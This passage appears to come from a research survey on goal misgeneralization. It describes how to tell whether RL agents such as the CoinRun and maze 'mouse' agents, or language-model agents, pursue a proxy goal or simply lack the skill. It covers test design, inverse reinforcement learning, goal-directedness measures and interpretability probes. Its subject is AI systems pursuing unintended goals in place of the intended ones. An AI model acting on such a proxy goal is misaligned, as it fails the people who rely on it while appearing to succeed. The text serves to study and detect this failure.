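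An agent that is stuck can look like one that has reached its goal. A corner-seeking mouse reaches its corner and stays there, while a confused mouse may shuffle between two squares until time runs out. Both earn zero true return, and discarding every run in which the agent stops making progress would remove the clearest cases of the wrong goal along with the confused ones. Recording where the agent stops over many levels helps, because a corner-seeker should stop in the same corner whatever the layout. But the stopping place must also make sense as a goal, and it did not for Shah and colleagues' upside-down agent.

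An agent can reach the intended target by accident on its way to the proxy, or reach the proxy on its way to the target. If the cheese sits in the only corridor leading to the corner, a corner-seeking mouse runs into it and the episode ends. The mouse earns the full true return and no proxy return, just as a cheese-seeking mouse would. Langosco and colleagues controlled for this in Maze II by excluding such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a maze containing cheese and a dish, with the dish as the proxy, in which touching either object ends the episode. No run can score on both goals, but a dish in a narrow corridor blocks any cheese behind it, so they treated the dish as a wall when they calculated the best possible return.

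Another control is to compare two levels that differ only in whether the suspected proxy is present. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids written as text. Some grids had two equally short routes to the goal, one of them with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It might have favoured that route anyway, so they also ran it on identical grids without the key. Its paths with and without the key overlapped only partly, and it reached the goal slightly less often with the key present (71.4 per cent against 75.5 per cent).

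In a different set of grids, with a useless key and no door, the model reached the goal 98.9 per cent of the time and picked up the key in only 17 per cent of runs. Yet 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. Examining individual moves as well as where a run ends is useful because neither return would have shown this tendency clearly.

Several proxies may predict the same behaviour, so a high return on one is also evidence for any other goal that would have earned a high return in the same levels. Shah and colleagues' definition likewise allows several goals to fit one agent's behaviour. Evaluators can separate these goals by scoring the agent under each one and building levels where they predict different behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues did this with a permeable end wall in CoinRun, the agent went straight through the wall all 114 times it reached it. This rules out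 stopping at the wall as the goal, though the agent could still have been pursuing something else to the right. The next section covers methods that spread probability over many possible goals instead of testing a few by hand.

Finally, the time limit can change the diagnosis. An agent that is slowly heading for the right place looks incapable if the limit is too short. A long limit gives a corner-seeker time to find the cheese by chance, and even a random agent will often reach the target. Arghal and colleagues scaled the limit to the level, cutting runs off at 1.5 times the length of the shortest path in their main tests, which removed cases where the model was moving back and forth. This is strict, since an agent that takes a few wrong turns on a short route will run out of time. Plotting how many runs have reached each target after 10, 20 or 50 steps avoids having to choose a single limit.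 It can also reveal failures that begin late, such as the one in Monster Gridworld.

### Could the agent have achieved the intended goal?

Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the mouse could have reached the cheese if it had tried. A high proxy return shows only that the mouse can find its way to the corner. The definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly requires the agent to be robustly capable in the new situations, so that lack of capability alone does not explain its failure.

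One check is to test the agent on a matched task that needs the same skills but doesn't set the two goals against each other. Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal, which preserves the grid's size, wall density and shortest path length. The researchers compared each grid with its altered copy using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the gains and losses balance. They found no significant difference on any measure. If an agent fails after such a change, longer routes or extra walls cannot be the reason.

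Two mazes that are equally hard for a path-finding program may not be equally hard for the agent. A mouse trained with cheese in the top left corner may have had little practice at moving down and right, so a reflected maze would test this skill and its goal at the same time. A better comparison maze would keep the cheese in the top left corner but make the route wind down and right. A mouse that manages this has the steering skills it needs to reach cheese elsewhere. It might still be unable to recognize cheese away from the corner, and this maze would not reveal that because the mouse can succeed without looking for the cheese.

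Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure the component skills separately. They use "goal-directedness" in a narrower sense than usual, for how fully an agent uses its capabilities on a task it has been given. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

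where the first term is the agent's average return, π₀ is a policy that acts at random, and the maximum is over policies with the same capabilities as the agent. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than chance, and 1 means it did as well as its capabilities allow, even if it did not solve the task perfectly.

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would have built had it measured every block that carefully. Most models built shorter towers than the simulated ones, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger job.

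A low score on this measure shows that an agent has skills it isn't using, but not what, if anything, it is pursuing instead. The method also assumes that the researchers have listed all the relevant skills, and the agent may lack the skill of combining them. A score above 1 suggests that the researchers have misjudged the agent's capabilities. The method is difficult to apply to a maze agent because researchers can't just ask it to measure something or walk to a particular square.

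For agents that do not take instructions, brief retraining is a more direct check, and it puts Shah and colleagues' tuning test of capability into practice. To test the corner-seeking mouse, an experimenter would copy its network, train the copy on levels with cheese in random places, and train a new network on the same levels. The experimenter would then compare how many training steps each network takes to reach, say, 90 per cent of the best achievable return. If the copy takes far fewer, it probably already had most of the necessary skills.

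Almost any trained network will have some head start, though, even one that has only memorized a few routes, because it has already learned to pick out the walls and the mouse on the screen. The experiment therefore also needs a network that has learned the same images but is known to navigate badly. The corner-seeker should recover faster than that network if it can already navigate. Retraining can also teach a missing skill, so longer retraining gives weaker evidence of what the agent could do before.

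Slow recovery is also ambiguous. The corner-seeker may rarely touch the cheese and so have little reward to learn from. The experimenter can reduce this problem by starting some episodes next to the cheese. The old goal may also interfere with learning the new one, as it did in Brown and Young's two-stage training, so a competent agent could take a long time to change its goal.

Training a separate agent on the test conditions from the start can show that the task is learnable with a given network and algorithm, but not that the agent that failed had the skills to succeed. Shah and colleagues trained comparison agents this way in Monster Gridworld, on episodes as long as the test, and those agents succeeded.

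### What to report

The number of separately trained agents matters more than the number of test levels, because agents that differ only in their random seed can learn different goals. An average proxy return of 50 per cent could mean that every agent goes to the corner half the time, or that half of the agents always do. Researchers should publish the four scores for each seed as well as the average. "Seed" can also mean a repeated run of one trained model, as in the 30 seeds per task that Everitt and colleagues used. These runs show how much that model's behaviour varies, but not what another round of training would produce.

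Each score should have an interval and a statement of what the interval covers. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent preferred the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases in Maze II, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 81 to 94 per cent if the cases are treated as independent. This interval covers the uncertainty from testing a limited number of mazes but not the variation between agents trained the same way, so another such agent could prefer the line.

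For a claim about a training method, the interval should reflect the variation between agents. A common way to calculate it is bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the results with replacement and measures how much the average changes. Here it should resample whole agents, not individual levels. Many papers instead shade one standard error around the average, which overstates certainty when there are few seeds. With only three seeds, as in the longest training runs of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a conventional 95 per cent interval extends about 4.3 standard errors either side of the average.

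The most useful reference points for a score are the best achievable return, the return of an agent trained directly on distinguishing levels, and the rate at which an agent would hit each target by accident. Many researchers use random actions as the zero point, but Marklund and colleagues warn that this means different things in different environments. An agent acting randomly in the building game Minecraft would change almost nothing, whereas in some environments random actions could do serious damage. An agent that beats the random baseline there might still do worse than no agent at all, so the return with no agent present is worth reporting too.

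Researchers should also say how many runs they excluded and why. The safest approach is to choose exclusions from the level's layout before the agent runs. Everitt and colleagues left out runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, which happened occasionally with smaller models. That may be acceptable for measuring how fully a model uses its skills, but in a test meant to separate the wrong goal from lack of skill, the unfinished runs may be the capability failures, so researchers should count them.

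## Inferring a goal from trajectories

Comparing an agent's true and proxy returns works only if someone has already guessed the proxy. Another approach is to list many possible goals and calculate how well each one predicts the agent's *trajectories*, which are records of the states and actions in each episode. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, because it works backwards from behaviour to a reward function.

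The calculation will find a best-fitting goal for anything that moves, including a mouse moving at random. A useful test therefore also has to allow for behaviour that has no goal.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) based such a test on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that people can explain a system either by its mechanism or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the temperature near the setting". For a neural network that plays the board game Go well, a mechanical description is mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

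In their test, a *device* follows a fixed rule that maps what it observes to what it does, while an *agent* chooses actions that serve some reward function. (Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, "agent" covers both.) Langosco and colleagues use the test in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. They calculate the probability of a trajectory τ under each hypothesis:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

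Here R ranges over possible reward functions and d over possible fixed rules. The priors η are the probabilities that the observer gives them before seeing the trajectory. Each sum is a *mixture*, an average of many predictions weighted by their priors. If the observer starts out thinking agents and devices equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability that the trajectory came from an agent:

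$$p(\text{agt}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

A reward function alone does not determine how likely an action is, so the observer also needs a model of how agents act. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise takes one of the others at random. Since ε is unknown, they average over every value from 0 to 1. Suppose that exactly one of four actions is best at each step, and that the agent takes the best one in k of T steps. The average is then

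$$p(\tau\mid R)=\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{k}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\right)^{T-k}d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}\,3^{\,T-k}}$$

A mouse that makes the best move 12 times out of 12 therefore has a likelihood of 1/13. If one of the 12 moves is wrong, the likelihood falls to 1/468.

The devices in this test are much simpler and react only to the kind of square in front of them and their own last move. Orseau and colleagues tested both hypotheses on handmade trajectories. They measured fit by the negative logarithm of the probability, so lower is better. A system running in circles fitted the device mixture better than the agent mixture (18.0 against 37.5), and so did one that turned whenever it met a wall (20.1 against 45.6). A system that took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon 36 steps away still fitted the agent mixture better (72.0 against 83.5), because few simple reaction rules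 would have reached the balloon.

### The gridworld results

Langosco and colleagues say that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. They checked this definition on a 20 × 20 grid with four kinds of scripted behaviour:

- In the training case, the policy takes the shortest path to a goal that is always on the same square.
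- In goal misgeneralization, the goal moves but the policy still takes the shortest path to the old square.
- In the capability failure, the policy has memorized one route. It starts somewhere else and moves at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to cross the route, which it then follows.
- The robust policy takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Posterior from these values | Reported posterior |
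|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training case | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999997 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999999 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.047 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.999999998 | 0.9999 |

The posterior depends only on the gap between the two logarithms. For goal misgeneralization and the capability failure, it is

$$\frac{e^{-14.1}}{e^{-14.1}+e^{-30}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-15.9}}\approx 0.9999999 \qquad\qquad \frac{e^{-72}}{e^{-72}+e^{-69}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{3}}\approx 0.047$$

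The reported 0.0674 corresponds to a gap of about 2.63 rather than 3. Rounding can explain the difference. If 72 and 69 are rounded to whole numbers, the gap could be anywhere from 2 to 4, and the posterior from 0.12 down to 0.018.

The result for the capability failure is less decisive than it looks. The device score is almost exactly the negative log-likelihood of fifty random choices among four actions, which is 50 × ln 4, or 69.3. The device mixture therefore had not captured a rule behind the behaviour, and it came out ahead because the agent mixture did slightly worse than chance. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result from 100 random moves, with a posterior of 0.08 for an agent. A low posterior means that no goal on the list explains the trajectory well, and the observer still has to check whether any simple rule does.

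The misgeneralizing policy and the robust policy both count as agents, and only the test reward distinguishes them. Both are easy cases because they are scripted to follow shortest paths without mistakes. Langosco and colleagues did not calculate the mixtures for their trained CoinRun or maze agents.

### From the posterior to a named goal

The same calculation ranks the possible goals. Given that the trajectory came from an agent, the posterior probability of each reward function is proportional to how well it predicts the trajectory, multiplied by its prior:

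$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

In the gridworld, the candidates were a reward for reaching each accessible square and a reward for reaching the goal wherever it was. During training, "go to the usual square" and "go to the goal" predict the same path, so training trajectories leave their relative probability the same as in the prior. Trajectories recorded after the goal moves can change it, because the two rewards then predict different paths.

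Suppose a mouse takes 12 steps to its usual corner. Every step is the single best move towards the corner, but only 6 are best for reaching the cheese. By the formula above, this trajectory is about 670,000 times more likely if the goal is the corner than if it is the cheese. But it is only 36 times more likely than if the goal is one square short of the corner, because 11 of the 12 moves also head towards that square. One trajectory can therefore be much stronger evidence against the cheese than it is for the exact square.

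The candidates above assume one goal per episode, but real agents may change goals partway through. Orseau and colleagues had a system head for a magenta balloon and then turn towards a green one. With a single fixed goal, the agent mixture scored 92.1, worse than the device mixture's 64.5 (lower is better). When they allowed the goal to switch, the agent mixture's score improved to 30.3. Langosco and colleagues left out goal switching, so their version could misclassify an agent like the maze-solving mouse of Mini and colleagues, which seemed to pursue the corner until it came near some cheese.

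The goal posterior in the balloon example also took time to settle. Between steps 3 and 19, the system was clearly avoiding the magenta balloon, but the posterior did not identify which of the other balloons the system was heading for, even after it had entered a corridor. Learned methods also have difficulty with partial trajectories. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the best model picked the right goal for 36 per cent of unfamiliar agents' trajectories when given half the path, and for 60 per cent when given nine-tenths.

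### Why several goals can stay tied

Even a complete trajectory may not be enough to identify an agent's goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why behaviour can fit many reward functions.

*Representational unidentifiability* comes from the way people write rewards down. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This ambiguity is harmless because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change which policy is best. Amin and Singh also include in this category the reward function that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour.

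*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the environments the observer has tried. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that takes the shortest path to square x from anywhere in a maze. Only x may be rewarding, or square y may also be mildly rewarding, so that the agent passes through it whenever doing so doesn't lengthen the path. Both explanations predict the same policy, so watching the agent in this maze for longer would not show which is correct.

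Langosco and colleagues point out that this second kind of ambiguity can produce goal misgeneralization when only the test levels distinguish the agent's goal from the intended one.

### New levels that break the tie

Amin and Singh address this problem by moving the maze's walls. In one altered maze, the agent's behaviour shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If the agent collects reward for as long as it stays on a square and has a discount factor of 0.8, it would choose y at exactly 4 steps over x at exactly 11 only if y's reward is at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of x's.

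To tell which of two goals an agent is pursuing, an observer needs a level where no route is best for both. Some distinguishing levels don't qualify, because the mouse can visit the corner and still collect the cheese without losing any reward.

The paths should also separate early, because each further step on which the goals require different moves strengthens the evidence. In the 12-step example, one move that is wrong for the cheese but right for the corner favours the corner by 36 to 1, and two such moves favour it by about 600 to 1. Varying the distances to the goals then shows how much the agent values one relative to the other, as in the maze with x and y.

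With complete control of the environment, an experimenter could recover the whole reward function up to the choice of units. Amin and Singh prove that the number of experiments grows only with log(d/δ), where d is the number of states and δ is the permitted error. Their procedure starts with direct choices between pairs of states, which identify the best and worst ones. It then offers the agent a choice between staying in some other state s and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. By repeatedly halving the range of α, the experimenter finds the point where the agent is indifferent, at which

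$$R(s)=\alpha R_{\min}+(1-\alpha)R_{\max}$$

Most experimenters can change an environment only in limited ways, such as by rearranging a maze's walls. Amin and Singh propose that they choose each new maze so that even its least informative result would rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

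These results assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment. Arghal and colleagues doubt that this and the other assumptions hold for language-model agents. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume instead that the agent trades reward against randomness in a known way, so the frequency of each action reveals the strength of the agent's preferences. They show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, then determine the reward up to a constant. Changing the environment is the practical option for a trained network, because its discount factor was set during training.

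Sometimes no distinguishing level is available. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that designers can train on distinguishing levels once they have found them, but acknowledges that other methods may be necessary if every level accessible before deployment is non-distinguishing. An observer limited to non-distinguishing levels also cannot tell from behaviour which goal the agent is pursuing.

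### Mistakes and false beliefs that look like goals

The accuracy of an inferred goal depends on the model of how the agent acts. Langosco and colleagues assume that mistakes are random, but a network's mistakes are often systematic. If a mouse cannot recognize cheese beside a wall and always walks past it, an observer who assumes random mistakes may conclude that the mouse prefers cheese in the open. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a wrong model of behaviour can lead to unsound conclusions about the reward. Collecting more trajectories does not correct the error and makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

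False beliefs can also mislead an observer who already knows the goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical system that chooses between two treatments to maximize a patient's outcome, which also depends on blood pressure. The system has learned the exact effects of both treatments in its training population. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match on everything observed in training but lead to opposite treatment choices for the new patients. With outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the advantage the system expects from one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

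They also prove when an observer can rule out a decision in a changed environment, assuming that the system is competent in training and chooses what it believes is best. Roughly, prediction is easier if the new condition was already common in training. In the example, a system could choose the worse treatment while still pursuing the patient's health. An observer who diagnosed this failure by considering only the system's possible goals might mistake a false belief about causes for a proxy goal.

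### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The agents-and-devices test gives the probability that a system is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random choice does. For a utility function U, which plays the role of a reward function here, their measure of a policy π is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log \pi_{\beta}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

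where |A| is the number of available actions and π_β is a model of an agent that pursues U with skill β. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches the best policy. In between, π_β is the most random policy that achieves a given average utility, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. This is the "maximum entropy" in the name, since entropy is a measure of randomness. Choosing the β that predicts best allows a clumsy agent to count as goal-directed too.

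Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, which moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model also does so 80 per cent of the time, which gives

$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln 0.5\approx -0.50+0.69=0.19$$

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that moves toward it 80 per cent of the time, because β can be negative. Multiplying the score by the sign of the mouse's performance relative to chance would distinguish the two.

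A small extension shows how the measure could expose a proxy. Suppose the mouse always goes left because the cheese was on the left throughout training. On the training levels, "get the cheese" and "go to the left-hand end" both score 0.69. If the cheese is moved to the right in half the levels, "go to the left-hand end" still scores 0.69, but "get the cheese" scores 0, even though the mouse still eats the cheese in the other half. Its true return alone would have suggested that it was partly pursuing the cheese.

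If the goal is unknown, an observer can search over a class of utility functions and report the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a windy 4 × 10 grid with a goal in one corner and a cliff along the top. When they made the policy more random, the scores for the true reward and the best-fitting utility function both fell. When they enlarged the goal region, the score for the true reward fell because more policies did well by accident, but the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behavior fit a utility function that rewarded only those squares.

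The score depends heavily on what the observer measures. Every deterministic policy is as goal-directed as possible towards its own actions, so a language model would get a meaningless top score if the goal being measured were to write whatever it writes. An agent pursuing something that nobody thought to measure may score close to zero. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not as evidence against it. Larger problems also allow higher scores, so scores are best compared within one environment.

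### Goal-directedness relative to capability

Maximum entropy goal-directedness makes an unskilled agent look less committed to its goal. The mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time may smell the right direction only 80 per cent of the time. It would then be doing as well as its sense of smell allows, so the capability-adjusted score of Everitt and colleagues, introduced earlier to separate skill from its use, would be (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If its sense of smell is perfect, that score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The maximum entropy score is 0.19 in both cases.

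In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The tasks included building a tall tower from blocks of unknown height and dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions, 20 per cent of the models' actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupted them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full capabilities. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but no better than other models when it was part of a larger task, which lowered its score.

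Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, fell short in one run because it measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall somewhat but did not eliminate it. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects more than the quirks of one task. All of these models are now well behind the best current ones, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

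The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained the models to write short outputs or finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measurement. If so, a low score could indicate a proxy goal.

### Priors, habits and scale

The choice of prior can reverse the diagnosis of the same behavior. Suppose a mouse walks ten squares along a corridor to a dead end, and every step looks the same to a device. The device mixture of Orseau and colleagues, which weights every set of action probabilities equally, gives this walk a probability of 1/286. A goal at the dead end gives it a probability of 1/11. If there are four equally likely goals and the other three give the walk a very low probability, the agent mixture gives it about 1/44, and the posterior for an agent is 0.87. With 400 such goals, the agent mixture gives it about 1/4,400,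 and the posterior falls to 0.06.

The range of devices considered matters just as much. Orseau and colleagues' devices see only one square ahead, so almost any sensible route through a maze looks purposeful by comparison. If the range includes every possible program, some of the devices can simulate agents, and no amount of observed behaviour can raise the odds that the system is an agent above a fixed limit. They suggest giving less weight to programs that take longer to run.

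Maximum entropy goal-directedness compares behaviour only with random choice, not with goalless devices. A mouse that always goes left therefore scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching the left-hand end, whether it has that goal or just a habit. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could start the mouse in different places or block its usual route, so that reaching the same spot requires different moves. A mouse with a simple habit will repeat its usual moves and fail to reach the spot. A mouse with a sufficiently elaborate habit would still reach it, and under a behavioural definition of goals it would count as having one.

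The calculations quickly require too much computation in realistic environments. The gridworld test has to find the best actions for every possible goal in every level, which is easy with 400 squares but not for a platform game seen as pixels. Langosco and colleagues call their definition practically limited for this reason, and because it is hard to choose a useful prior over goals. Another common model, which makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, requires a sum over all possible trajectories for each goal. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) avoids the sum by training an approximate posterior over goals. *IR$^3$* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained on human feedback, and produces a separate reward network that auditors can inspect. Both methods make inference more practical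 but do not remove the ambiguity between goals that predict the same behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these measures can be objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and an observer can always divide the goal more finely. Adding a second mouse makes goals harder to infer, since each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do. Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, similarly argue that agency can only be measured relative to a frame of reference.

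This objection is stronger against a claim to have found *the* goal than against a comparison between two specified goals. A designer who wants to know whether a mouse is pursuing the cheese or the corner does not need to know whether it would also pursue olives. Finer distinctions start to matter when they would lead to different behavior in deployment, for example if someone replaces the cheese with a different kind.

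## Evidence from inside the network

When the cheese is in the corner, a cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse take the same path, but their networks may compute it differently. An experimenter can read a network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce as they process an image, and check whether any vary with the cheese's position. The experimenter can also change the activations so that the network responds as if the cheese were elsewhere. This serves a similar purpose to a distinguishing level and is useful when nobody can build one. However, the altered activations may never have occurred in training, so an odd response to them may reveal little about ordinary behaviour.

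Evidence about an internal feature, such as the position of the cheese, comes in three grades:

- An experimenter can decode the feature, meaning that the activations are enough to work out its value.
- The feature influences action, so changing the activations that carry it changes what the agent does.
- The feature functions as the goal, so the agent chooses actions because they lead to it. Changing the goal should send the agent to a new destination by whatever route the maze requires, without changing what it knows about the maze.

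A mouse that seeks the corner could meet the first two standards for cheese. Its network might represent the cheese without this affecting the mouse's actions, or it might use the cheese as a landmark for finding the corner.

### The actor and the critic in CoinRun

PPO trains the policy, also called the *actor*, together with a *critic*, which estimates the reward still to come. During training, PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate. After training, only the actor affects what the agent does. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the actor and critic share the network that processes the image.

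The critic seems a natural place to look for a goal because it estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues averaged its estimates over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Even a perfect critic would give high estimates near the end of a training level, where the coin is close and few hazards remain. The coin's lack of effect is more revealing, because without a coin there is no reward to predict.

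The actor's proxy was "move right", while the critic's was "be at the wall". In the permeable-wall test described earlier, the actor always ran straight through the wall, yet in a typical episode the critic's estimate peaked just before it, where the coin usually lies in training. An actor seeking the situations that the critic rated highest would have stopped there or turned back.

The actor and critic disagree, even though the critic helped train the actor, because the training episodes ended at the coin, next to the wall, and the actor never learned what to do beyond that point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also explains that the actor needs features for choosing actions, while the critic needs features for predicting returns. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that actors and critics with separate networks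 extract different information, and that actors benefit from features that hold across levels. "Move right" holds across levels, but the actor and critic in the CoinRun agents shared most of their network, so this is only a partial explanation.

Someone who examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. Conversely, Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values, so a critic that responds properly to coins could give false reassurance. The critic's estimate is also a forecast rather than a preference, so a low estimate may mean that the agent tends to die in that situation, not that it would avoid it.

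### Attribution maps

An *attribution map*, or saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Langosco and colleagues made maps for the critic by calculating how sensitive its estimate was to each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, and enemies and buzzsaws sometimes did too. Because buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate, which makes little sense, the researchers considered only the size of each effect. The maps suggested that the wall mattered more than the coin but could not show whether the coin mattered at all. Comparing images with and without the coin tested this more directly.

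A map can also make a fragile strategy look sensible. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes agents trained on Pong, a table-tennis video game. Their maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as though the agents were aiming the ball past the opponent. But when the researchers hid the opponent, an agent that had easily beaten this opponent could no longer return the ball. The map had shown that the opponent's paddle mattered but not how the agent used it, which was probably as a guide to the ball's height.

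*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) criticizes researchers for reading human ideas such as "aiming" into saliency maps and for making claims that no experiment could refute. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) try to avoid these problems by adding up the attribution for each object over a fixed set of images and then testing behaviour. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, agents trained with the algorithms DQN or QR-DQN gave about 60 per cent of their attribution to the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for agents trained with PPO or A2C. Changing the bricks' colour removed nearly all of the DQN and QR-DQN agents' reward at some points in training, but hardly affected the other agents. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the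 agents.

The same researchers added a second, unrewarded ball to Pong. The maps showed that agents still paid some attention to it, and when they could play only one ball, they sometimes chose the unrewarded one. Both results indicate that the second ball influenced the agents' actions, although most of their attention and choices went to the rewarded ball.

### The cheese channels of the maze network

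Mini and colleagues examined the network of the mouse trained with cheese in the top right 5 × 5 squares. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that works like a coarse map of the maze. They inspected the channels with the cheese in different places and found 11 in which positive activations followed the cheese.

They then ran the network on one maze while replacing the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. The replacement changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by carrying information about the cheese's position, though they seem to carry some other information too.

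When the researchers set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, a point in channel 55, to a large positive value, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each target square. In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. Squares far from the mouse's usual route to the top right corner were harder to target.

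Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the edits could instead be changing the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. A mouse that wanted cheese but was misled about its location would also go to the wrong place. The replacement experiments give this reading some support. Activations from a maze with cheese near the corner drew the mouse to that spot, whereas activations from a maze with cheese far from the corner did not. The channels seem to supply a location, and other parts of the network help determine whether the mouse goes there. The experiments are good evidence that the channels influence the mouse's actions, but weaker evidence that they function as its goal.

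Another experiment recorded how the whole layer changed when cheese appeared in a maze, then subtracted that difference while the mouse was choosing its moves. Over 100 mazes, this made moves towards the cheese much less likely, often as if the mouse could not see it. Adding the difference did not make those moves more likely. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

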